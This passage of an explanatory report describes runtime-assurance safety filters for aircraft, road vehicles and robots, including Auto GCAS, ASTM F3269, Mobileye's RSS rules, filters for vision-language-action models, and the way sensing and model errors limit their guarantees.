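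Pilots also trusted the system because its manoeuvre resembled what they had learned to do themselves, the cockpit display showed what it was doing, and they could switch it off. Test pilots trusted it more when they knew it was 98% reliable. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the same percentage for the share of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain that the system can prevent.

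The right balance between missing a danger and intervening unnecessarily depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person in the way but can reopen unnecessarily without doing much harm.

### A filter for human pilots

The primary controller in an F-16 with Auto GCAS is the human pilot. The system's success is good evidence for the architecture, because a separate monitor and a simple backup manoeuvre saved aircraft after the primary controller had failed completely. But the Air Force did not build it to cope with complex or frequently updated software, or to protect bystanders, since the people at risk were mainly the pilots.

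Technical progress explains the timing better. Auto GCAS needed accurate navigation, a digital terrain map and a computer that could predict the recovery in flight. The Air Force approved it for aircraft with compatible digital computers. This fits the fourth reason given by Hobbs and colleagues, faster onboard computation. The Air Force's work on runtime assurance for adaptive controllers was a separate initiative.

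The order of priorities also depends on having a competent pilot. When a sensor fails, Auto GCAS leaves a trained person in control, which is no worse than flying without the system. If an unverified neural network were flying, nobody would have good reason to trust it on its own. The primary controller can also interrupt Auto GCAS or switch it off, so the system cannot guarantee safety independently of that controller. Engineers who adapt it for autonomous aircraft would have to remove these options or give them to a human supervisor.

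Use of Auto GCAS by human pilots is still growing. Lockheed Martin planned to begin fielding it on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft.

### ASTM's standard for runtime assurance

The Air Force could approve Auto GCAS for its own aircraft, but a civil manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority. The usual evidence is *design-time assurance*, showing that each component was developed with enough rigour. Software is usually developed under the DO-178C standard. A manufacturer may be unable to provide this evidence for a neural network, or for a commercial component whose supplier never kept the necessary records.

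ASTM, an organization that publishes technical standards, offered another approach in its standard F3269. The first edition was *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has a title without the words "Flight" and "Unmanned". GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists only these two editions.

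The standard describes a Simplex architecture with one addition, a component that checks incoming data:

| ASTM's term | Role | Must it be assured? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the task; this is the primary controller or another untrusted component | No |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other components use it | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects when the complex function misbehaves or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state | Yes |
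| Switch | Passes on the output that the monitor has selected | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state, perhaps with reduced abilities | Yes |

The input manager compares independent measurements. If satellite navigation shows that a drone has dropped 50 m in a second while its air pressure sensor shows a steady height, at least one must be wrong. This check is meant to keep the monitor from acting on bad data.

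ASTM requires the trusted components to meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were members of the group that drafted the standard's second edition, explain the principle in *ASTM F3269*. Engineers first work out the level that the complex function would need if it had to be trusted, and the components that bound it must meet that level. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the strictest level. The manufacturer does not have to verify the complex function itself to that level.

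A monitor and a recovery function must also be available at every point where the complex function operates. Suppose a manufacturer wants a delivery drone to fly at up to 25 m/s. Its monitor is reliable only up to 20 m/s. One recovery function can land the drone from any height, but only from speeds up to 15 m/s. The other is a parachute, which works at any speed but needs a height of 40 m to open. The drone may then fly only as follows:

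| Speed | Below 40 m | Above 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 m/s | permitted: can land | permitted: can land or use the parachute |
| 15 to 20 m/s | forbidden: no recovery function | permitted: can use the parachute |
| 20 to 25 m/s | forbidden: no monitor | forbidden: no monitor |

The manufacturer can accept these limits or develop a better monitor and recovery function. Improving the complex function would not change the table.

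The standard also separates the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. A drone flying towards a boundary at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m if the filter takes half a second to respond, and another 22.5 m if it then brakes to a stop at 5 m/s². The threshold must therefore lie at least 30 m before the boundary. ASTM counts any crossing of the boundary as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the complex function did to cause it.

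In the 2017 edition of its standard, ASTM advised manufacturers to design, test and validate the complex function appropriately, and to treat repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that it was performing badly. ASTM also asked them to minimize nuisance interventions, because these undermine users' confidence. Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that a manufacturer could get partial credit for assurance work already done on the complex function. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation supports this, because the risk from an imperfect filter depends on how often it has to intervene.

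### What regulators have accepted so far

F3269 gives manufacturers guidance on the evidence to submit, but a published standard does not bind an aviation authority, which still decides whether that evidence is enough. When ASTM's committee wrote the standard, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. One of Nagarajan's co-authors works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but their paper explains the committee's draft and does not state the FAA's position.

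The FAA has certified automatic backups for human pilots. The clearest example is Autoland, which the navigation company Garmin developed for light aircraft. If the pilot stops responding or somebody activates it, Autoland finds an airport, contacts the control tower and lands. It launched in 2020 after FAA certification, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*, reports a further approval in September 2026 for an aircraft whose passengers can activate the system from several places in the cabin.

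More than 2,500 aircraft now have Autoland, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026), but only one activation in a real emergency has been recorded. In December 2025, a Beechcraft Super King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver, air traffic controllers could not reach its two pilots, and Autoland landed the aircraft safely. The aircraft's owner said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, so they might have landed safely without it. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, so confidence in Autoland has to rest mainly on its design and testing.

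When the FAA certified Autoland, it accepted an automatic system as a backup for licensed pilots. Manufacturers of autonomous aircraft instead want permission to use a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, on the grounds that it has a verified backup. Autoland's approval does not settle whether that is acceptable, but it suggests that a manufacturer can certify an elaborate recovery function, which is one of the things F3269 requires.

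Nagarajan and colleagues see an opportunity for runtime assurance in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's "specific category" for drones, where requirements depend on the risk of the particular mission. A filter that keeps a drone within a permitted area, height or speed could reduce that risk and help to justify the operation without anyone having to certify the complex function. For machine learning itself, the agency has recommended checking the data, the learning process and the finished model. The network would still need these checks even with a filter.

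Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. Hobbs told Castrejon that methods for verifying new autonomous systems typically arrive about a decade after the systems themselves, and that she hopes runtime assurance can fill the gap.

Military test flights already use runtime assurance with a human as the backup. On the X-62A and a modified Learjet, a monitor confines experimental programs to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle. If a program flies the aircraft outside that range, a pilot takes over. ASTM's standard also allows a human to act as the recovery function if the person can take over in time. A drone that may lose its radio link would need an automatic recovery function, which the manufacturer would have to verify to the full level.

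## Adoption in road vehicles and robots

Auto GCAS protects aircraft from the mistakes of trained pilots, so its record is weak evidence about why engineers put filters around complex programs. Designers of off-road vehicles, cars and robot arms have also built such filters, and they usually explain why in their publications. Their reasons are a check on the three pressures Hobbs and colleagues name: people nearby, controllers too complex to verify, and frequent updates.

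### An off-road vehicle with a filter on its own chip

John Deere, which makes farm and construction machinery, worked with University of Illinois researchers on a filter for an off-road vehicle. Bak (2009) explains in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* that the motive was complexity, since formally verifying all of a machine's control software is often impractical. His design is a Simplex architecture with the vehicle's complex control software as the primary controller.

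Early Simplex designs ran both controllers and the decision logic as application programs. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, point out that even a verified filter then depends on the operating system and the processor underneath it. If the operating system freezes, so does the filter, along with the controller it supervises. The group therefore built the filter as a circuit. *S3A* (2012) describes moving the backup controller and the decision logic to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one job, while the complex controller stays on an ordinary processor. The group tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a heart pacemaker. The pendulum version withstood deliberate faults in both the control software and the operating system.

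A separate chip also keeps updates to the control software from interfering with the filter. *S3A* uses the same separation to protect against malware. The filter handles a controller that an attacker has taken over like any other controller that may issue bad commands. Hobbs and colleagues do not include protection from attackers in their list of five reasons.

The engineers still needed a switching rule that guaranteed safety without intervening too often. In *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions*, Bak, Greer and Mitra (2010) derived one automatically for the John Deere vehicle. They divided the continuous states into a finite number of regions, then used a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible sequence of moves between regions.

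Grouping states into regions can make the filter brake a car earlier than necessary. Suppose a car approaching a wall can brake at 5 m/s², and one region contains all states between 40 and 41 m from the wall at speeds between 20 and 21 m/s. A car at 41 m and 20 m/s can still stop, because it needs 40 m, but a car at 40 m and 21 m/s needs 44.1 m and will crash. The model checker has to treat the whole region as unsafe, so the filter will brake both cars, although the first could have waited. Smaller regions reduce this unnecessary braking but take longer to check.

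Bak and his co-authors verified that the resulting decision logic was correct and fast enough. Their case study shows that a large manufacturer was interested in the method, but not that it sold vehicles with the filter. It also shows that complexity was already reason enough for interest in the method in 2009, when few machines had learned controllers.

Off-road driving also provides a case in which nearby people played no part. *HOUND* (2023) describes a low-cost research vehicle for fast driving on dirt hills, grassland and gravel. Such a vehicle can wreck itself in an empty field by rolling over, and this happens too quickly for someone watching from outside to intervene. On level ground, a vehicle starts to tip when

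v² / r > g × w / (2h),

where v is its speed, r the radius of the turn, w the distance between its left and right wheels, and h the height of its centre of mass. If w is twice h, the tightest safe turn has a radius of about 2.5 m at 5 m/s but about 10 m at 10 m/s. HOUND's designers added a low-level system that prevents rollovers whatever the driving program requests. Their stated reason was money, because a vehicle that rarely rolls over needs less reinforcement.

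### Mobileye's rules for responsible driving

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules seven months before the fatal crash in Tempe. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give reasons for the rules that match all three pressures. They expect that society will not tolerate deaths caused by machines. They also consider it infeasible to prove safety by driving, and note that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting the driving again.

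"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets a target of one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than its estimate of one fatal accident in a million hours for human drivers. It estimates that testing a car against this target would take 30 billion miles at 30 mph, although 95% confidence would take three times as many. The estimate for human drivers is about three times RAND's death rate at the same speed, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference.

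Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors add two motives that Hobbs and colleagues do not list. First, existing car standards covered broken hardware and software bugs but not bad driving decisions, which a car can make without either fault. Second, if a car kills someone, people will want to know why, which is hard to establish when the car's behaviour comes entirely from data.

RSS does not promise that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. The rules instead define when a car would be responsible:

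1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another driver.
3. Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, the mathematics gives the shortest safe distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f:

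d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a the most it may accelerate during that time, b the least it will brake afterwards, and B the most the front car will brake. The formula describes the worst permitted case. The front car brakes as hard as possible while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car then brakes as gently as the rules allow. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

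Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and another 55.1 m while braking, and the front car needs 25 m to stop. The safe distance is therefore 40.4 m. The table shows the effect of changing one value.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car needs 1.5 s to respond | 73.4 m |
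| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| The front car is travelling at only 10 m/s | 59.1 m |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The choice of B, the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead, is partly political because it trades traffic flow against safety. If every car left enough room for the car ahead to stop instantly, a lane of 5 m cars at 20 m/s would carry about 1,020 cars an hour, compared with 1,590 if B were 8 m/s². But if B is 8 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind could hit it at 6.3 m/s. Mobileye therefore wants regulators to set such values.

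When the distance becomes too short, the rear car must make the *proper response*. It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. A proof similar to the one for the simple braking filter shows that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds properly cannot hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead stays within the assumed limits.

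RSS also reduces conflicts between safety rules. In the earlier example, a car between a wall and a truck could not both avoid the wall and avoid being hit from behind. Under RSS, the truck is responsible for keeping its distance, so the car brakes for the wall. The program can calculate the highest permitted acceleration for each surrounding vehicle separately and obey the lowest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors note that this would fail if a rule required the front car to speed up for someone approaching from behind. The drawback is that the car may accept a collision for which another driver is responsible.

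The rules can be implemented in more than one way. A program can use them as a safety filter by checking each planned action against them during the drive and imposing the proper response if the action breaks a rule. The planner is then the primary controller, and it may be a neural network.

The mathematics has had some scrutiny from outside the company. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction or towards each other. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers the rules unusual because they break safety down into conditions a program can check, but treats a safety proof for a whole automated driving system as a goal not yet reached.

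Neither work confirms Mobileye's larger claim, that 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensing to a level of one death in a billion hours. The claim assumes that separate sensing subsystems fail independently. If one subsystem made no dangerous error in 100,000 hours, its error rate would be below one in 33,000 hours at 95% confidence. Multiplying the rates of two such subsystems gives less than one hour in a billion in which both err. The experiments with multiple versions of a program showed that this multiplication can be badly wrong when failures have a common cause. For sensing, heavy rain could be such a cause.

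### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

A driving program can obey every rule about safe distances and still fail at its job. Suppose a delivery car has fuel for 10 km, its next checkpoint is 4 km away, and its destination is 5 km past the checkpoint. A 2 km detour before the checkpoint would endanger nobody, but the car would run out of fuel 1 km short of its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a filter that rejects commands that would cause such failures. Tsai and Hariri designed it because, they say, existing filters check for collisions and lane departures but not for missed checkpoints, forbidden areas or an exhausted fuel budget.

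The primary controller is a planner that issues high-level commands. The filter simulates each command several steps ahead and accepts it only if, at every step, the car stays safe and can still complete the mission. Otherwise, a fallback controller follows the lane and slows down.

Tsai and Hariri tested the filter in a simple highway simulator, where they inserted faults into the planner's commands. Each method had to cope with 108 runs:

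| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Runs that violated a restricted area | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex filter for vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Check of the present mission state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The third row supports the same conclusion as the constraint set. The check detected many faults, but usually too late to save the mission. Prediction helped only when it extended far enough ahead. When predicting one step ahead, the filter completed 52% of missions and used the fallback about 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times.

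The filter also helped a neural network that had learned highway driving by trial and error. In 36 runs, the network completed 28% of its missions without the filter, 75% with it, and 25% with a filter for vehicle safety alone.

These results come from faults that the researchers designed to be of the same three types that the filter looks for. A planner's real mistakes may be different. In runs without faults, the filter wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% with six steps and 2% with eight. This irregular pattern suggests a small sample.

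The failed missions are more worrying, because in 24 of the 30 that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the car also broke a vehicle safety rule. In all 30, the fallback had already taken over. They conclude that the fallback was too weak, particularly in dense traffic. Such failures are possible because the filter simulates only the planner's command. It does not check whether the fallback could keep the car safe from the resulting state, which is the check that gives a Simplex filter its guarantee.

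A mission filter may also make the mission more likely to fail, because slowing down uses up time that the mission needs. Designers who add mission rules to a safety filter also have more to verify, and the benefit may only be commercial. Where a failed mission harms nobody, it may be better to keep the mission check in a separate, less rigorously verified layer.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

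Vision-language-action models are far too large for current verification programs to check, and their developers want robots to use them near people, in homes and workshops. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) write in *VLPSA* that the lack of formal guarantees is a critical gap between what these models can do and reliable use alongside people. They built a filter for a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a popular model of this type.

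The model produces a short sequence of actions at a time, too slowly to react to a hand that suddenly enters the workspace. The filter therefore treats the sequence as a planned path and follows it in its own faster loop. In each cycle, it finds the joint speeds closest to those the path requires, subject to a control barrier function. The filter must avoid obstacles but may leave the path at a penalty.

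Engineers usually have to design a barrier function for a known set of obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues calculate one during operation from depth cameras, by solving Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive between obstacles. For a gripper that moves along a line between two obstacles 1 m apart, one solution is

h = 4x(1 − x),

where x is the distance from the left obstacle in metres. If h may fall by at most h per second, the gripper may approach the right obstacle at up to 1.2 m/s from 40 cm away, 0.38 m/s from 25 cm, 0.11 m/s from 10 cm, and 0.01 m/s from 1 cm.

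The filter applies this limit to many points on the arm's surface, not just the gripper. It enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between the points so that no obstacle can pass between them. When the arm picks up an object, the filter adds points around it and protects it like the rest of the arm.

Solving the equation on a fine grid takes too long when obstacles are moving. A cube with 1 m sides contains a million cells of 1 cm but only 15,625 cells of 4 cm. The filter therefore uses a coarse grid for the whole workspace and a fine one around the task. At each point it takes the larger of the two values of h. This is safe because a coarse cell counts as occupied if any part of it is, so the fine grid can only add free space.

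Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks with obstacles. The filter raised the share of cases in which the robot avoided collisions from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot also completed more tasks. The filter's guarantee depends on a map that fully encloses the obstacles and on motors that closely follow the commanded speeds, so some condition presumably did not hold in the remaining 8.8% of cases. The group also ran the system on a real robot arm among clutter and moving obstacles.

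Overrides normally reduce task performance, but a filter can improve it in cluttered scenes, where a collision often ends the task. *VLSA* (2025) also reports this improvement for an earlier filter called AEGIS. In one example, a robot arm was instructed to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. The unfiltered model drove the arm into an obstacle and failed, while the filtered arm went around it and finished. AEGIS protected only the end of the arm, and only from stationary obstacles.

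Safety filters help less when they have to estimate obstacles' positions from images. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests learned filters, including one that takes the safety rule as a written instruction, on 50 scenes per task. The filters reduced collisions, but those that relied on images still had high collision rates on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. Filters that received the true positions did better. Learned filters also lose much of the original advantage of runtime assurance, because engineers must verify a second network.

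*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) weakens the separation in another way. Its filter reads one of the model's internal attention layers, which weigh parts of the input against each other. The method works unchanged with different models, but retraining a model could change the numbers the filter reads, so developers would have to test the filter again after each update. They could avoid this if the filter depended only on the model's commands.

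### When an override confuses the model

A safety filter can push a robot into positions that were not covered by the demonstrations used to train its model. The robot stays safe, but the model may no longer produce actions that continue the task. A filter can limit this problem by only slowing the robot along its intended path, but then the robot cannot get past an obstacle that blocks the path.

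*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data instead. Developers usually record many repetitions of the most direct way to do a task. Huang and colleagues recorded the same number of demonstrations but varied the path, so that some curved or passed to the left or right. In another version, they placed obstacles in the way and recorded routes above and around them.

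Their argument compares how often the robot visits each state during training and when the filter is running. Suppose there are three routes, and all the ordinary demonstrations take the direct one. With the filter, the robot takes the direct route 40% of the time and the left and right routes 30% each.

| Demonstrations | Direct | Left | Right | Total difference from filtered operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
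| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 + 30 + 30 = 120 points |
| Varied only | 0% | 50% | 50% | 40 + 20 + 20 = 80 points |
| Half of each | 50% | 25% | 25% | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 points |

Huang and colleagues prove that if the varied demonstrations are closer to filtered operation than the ordinary ones are, so is any mixture of the two. The proof covers only the data, so they also tested two models on a real robot arm with obstacles in its path. The arm finished the task without a collision in 0% of runs with the ordinary models and 90% in the best case.

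In the earlier experiment with the inverted pendulum, networks that had learned under a filter still needed it afterwards. Huang and colleagues found the opposite problem, that a network trained without a filter may not work well with one. In both cases, the filter's proof remains valid when the developers change the network, but they have to test how useful the network is with the filter in place.

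### From physical commands to written ones

Some robots take their instructions from a language model, and a dangerous instruction can be recognized before the robot moves. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) presents SafeGate, which compares each task with a library of known hazards and rejects tasks that appear harmful. If it finds a hazardous task that the library does not cover, it prompts the user to add an entry. For each accepted task, it sets conditions that a monitor checks while the robot works.

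SafeGate accepted far fewer harmful tasks than competing methods and still accepted most safe ones. The tests on a real robot were only qualitative. Rejecting a task in advance is simpler than overriding a moving arm, because a robot that has not started usually needs no backup manoeuvre. But the check has to interpret language, and nobody can write a condition for that as exact as a stopping distance.

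### How the reasons have shifted

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes how engineers first wanted Simplex for safe upgrades and later applied it to security. The paper itself uses Simplex to guard components that learn from data. It also notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use, which makes every new application expensive.

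The robot studies also give a reason to use a filter when the controller does not change. Sha's group added a filter so that developers could change the controller freely, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues stress that theirs needs no retraining, so a developer can add it to a finished model. This is useful to a company that buys its model from someone else and cannot retrain it for safety.

These are all individual cases, and researchers are more likely to publish a filter that worked than a decision to do without one. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues wrote of a "rapidly growing volume of literature" on safe control and linked the new safety problems to robots' spread into new settings. This is an impression from specialists rather than a count of publications or machines in use. Most of the robot filters here are also still research prototypes, so they are better evidence of researchers' interest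 than of adoption by manufacturers.

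## Dependence on sensing, models and a safe fallback

A safety filter's proof holds for any primary controller, provided that the filter has accurate information about the state of the machine and its surroundings, its model of the machine is accurate, and a safe fallback exists. Engineers can meet these conditions more easily for a robot in a fenced cell than for a car in a busy street. The move into public places raised the demand for runtime assurance, but it also makes the safety guarantees harder to maintain.

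### A correct filter with a wrong distance

Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. Its sensor reports the wall 5 m further away than it really is. The filter starts braking when the sensor reads 40 m, but only 35 m remain. The car hits the wall at 7.1 m/s (25 km/h), even though the filter's calculations are correct.

With a constant error e and braking b, the car hits the wall at √(2be), provided it was travelling faster than that when the filter intervened. Approaching at 15 m/s instead of 20 would therefore not reduce the impact speed. Stronger brakes would increase it, because the filter would calculate a shorter stopping distance and intervene later. With braking of 8 m/s², the car would hit the wall at 8.9 m/s.

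If engineers know that the error never exceeds 5 m, they can subtract 5 m from every reading. This restores the guarantee, but the car will stop 10 m short of the wall whenever the sensor reads 5 m too near.

Such a bound is much harder to find for people than for walls. Autonomous machines usually locate people with a neural network that analyses camera images or laser scans. The network may locate most people to within 20 cm, but it may also miss someone completely, and no margin added to a distance helps if the network has not detected the person.

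A filter that uses the primary controller's perception will miss anyone the controller misses. In Tempe, Uber's software did not predict that the pedestrian would enter the car's path until shortly before the impact, so a filter relying on those predictions would also have acted too late. Shared perception falls under the common-cause term in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel bound, and engineers cannot reduce that term by verifying the filter more thoroughly.

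The filter can instead have its own sensor, such as a radar or laser scanner that measures the distance to any solid object without having to recognize it. Engineers must then decide what the filter does when the sensors disagree. If it always uses the shorter distance, the machine overlooks a person only when both sensors do, but it also brakes for every false obstacle from either one. If each sensor reports a false obstacle every 100 hours, the machine will brake unnecessarily about once every 50 hours. If the filter brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but a missed detection by either sensor can cause a collision. Separate sensors can also fail together, for example when a parked van hides a child from both.

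### Filters that allow for estimation errors

Another approach builds the error bound into the filter. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) did this for learned perception and related the largest possible error to how densely the training data covered a situation. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the idea with backup manoeuvres in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

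These filters have to choose a command without knowing exactly where the machine is. Some evaluate the barrier condition at the best estimate and add a margin. Others look for one command that would be safe in every state the machine could be in. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports that filters with a margin allow more collisions as the error grows, and that filters that cover every state make the robot slow down or stop when no command suits all of those states. For example, a robot heading for a post should steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right, so if it could be on either side, neither command suits both cases.

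Rober and his co-authors split the barrier condition into two parts. The first describes how the robot's present motion changes its safety, and here their filter assumes the worst possible state. The second describes the effect of the command, which the filter calculates from the best estimate so that the robot can choose a side. A quick calculation then shows whether the chosen command is safe in every possible state. If it is, the barrier condition also holds in the true state. They also trained a neural network to supply the margin, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee.

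They tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle, with 1,000 flights for each filter and error level:

| Filter | Unsafe flights, smaller error | Unsafe flights, larger error | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
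| Margin adapted to the error | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| One command for all possible states | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case motion, estimated effect of command | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that covered all possible states was safe, but it failed to reach the goal in time in 2 to 3% of flights.

Rober and colleagues then tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, that had to walk past two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its own movements and underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in seven of ten runs with a standard filter and in all ten with the learned margin.

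Ten successful runs rule out only failure rates above 26% at 95% confidence, so the simulations are the stronger evidence. In both tests, the researchers knew how large the errors could be and set the filter's error bound to cover them. The results show that a filter can handle a known error bound without becoming too cautious, but a developer would still have to justify the bound for a camera used on a street.

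### Predicting what people will do

Even a perfect sensor cannot measure where a person will be in two seconds. A filter can allow for every movement the person could make, but it then has to keep the machine clear of a large area. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a simulated vehicle that meets someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s or a Segway rider moving at up to 8 m/s, and either may be heading for any of nine destinations. In two seconds the pedestrian could cover 4 m and the rider 16 m.

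Hu's filter updates the probability of each possibility as the person moves and ignores those that become unlikely, such as the Segway once its probability falls below 20%. In 1,000 trials against a simulated person who tried to cause a failure, the vehicle stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that did not learn about the person, it stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%, so greater caution did not make the vehicle safer here. Both filters were neural approximations, so neither had the guarantee that an exact calculation would give.

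The simulated person also learned to deceive the vehicle by moving in ways that kept it from determining whether the person was a pedestrian or a rider. The exact version of the filter guarantees safety only if the person's actual movement always stays within the range the filter still allows for.

Since nobody can promise that, Hu calculates a probabilistic guarantee. If k of N simulated encounters end in failure, the failure probability is below ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

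Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true failure probability were ε. There were 438 failures in 20,000 encounters, which used a slightly stricter filter setting than the 1,000 trials. This result certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34% with 99.999% confidence.

The filter had wrongly ruled out the person's actual movement in 475 of these encounters, and 338 of those failed. When its prediction was right, only about one encounter in 200 failed. Hu trained a classifier to recognize starting situations where the prediction was likely to be wrong, and excluded them. A new set of 20,000 encounters then produced 107 failures, which raised the certified rate to 99.21%. The classifier rejected nearly 5% of situations, where the vehicle would need a more cautious filter or a human driver.

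A rate of 99.21% still allows one failure in about 127 encounters. Real pedestrians rarely try to get hit, so the true failure rate should be lower, but the guarantee covers only encounters like those in the simulation. Hu acknowledges this limit. Hu also assumes the filter's actions don't change the pattern of encounters, although people may behave differently when a car hesitates. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum, where occasional failures may be acceptable. They are more doubtful about driving, because extreme events may be too rare to affect the statistics.

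### When the machine no longer matches its model

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a filter's guarantee is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from its model. A wet patch of road, for example, can suddenly shrink the safe set, so that a car that was just inside it is now outside. Detecting the change immediately would not help, because the car can no longer stop in time.

A filter therefore needs a safety margin before anything goes wrong. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) combines such a margin with a monitor that detects physical changes. The monitor compares the machine's actual movement with the movement the model predicts for the same command. If the model predicts that a coasting car will hold its speed, but the car slows from 20 to 19.9 m/s in a tenth of a second, there is an unexplained deceleration of 1 m/s², which might come from a dragging wheel.

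RSimplex switches to the backup controller if the unexplained part exceeds what a healthy machine could produce, or if the state is about to leave a region called the safety envelope. The backup controller subtracts the estimated disturbance from its command, so the damaged machine moves almost like the model of the undamaged one. Wang and his co-authors prove a limit on the remaining difference and shrink the envelope by that amount, so the real machine stays inside the original envelope if the model would stay inside the smaller one.

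The comparison with the model works even when the primary controller's commands make no sense, so a software fault does not look like physical damage. In one simulation of an aircraft's pitching motion, the primary controller began issuing random commands at 0.25 s. The aircraft reached the edge of the envelope at 0.56 s, and the backup controller took over. It then kept the aircraft stable through two physical failures. In 5,000 other simulated runs, the monitor detected 99.9% of physical failures within 0.2 s. The monitor smooths its measurements, so it missed a disturbance that oscillated too quickly. The envelope rule would still catch such a failure, but later.

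RSimplex covers only some kinds of damage. Its design relies on sensors and actuators not failing, and on disturbances staying within a limit known in advance. It could compensate for a dragging wheel, but worn brakes change how the car responds to a braking command, and its model treats that response as fixed. A monitor also gets little information about the brakes when the car is not braking. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² shows that the tyres can deliver at least that much, but not that they could deliver 5 m/s² in an emergency.

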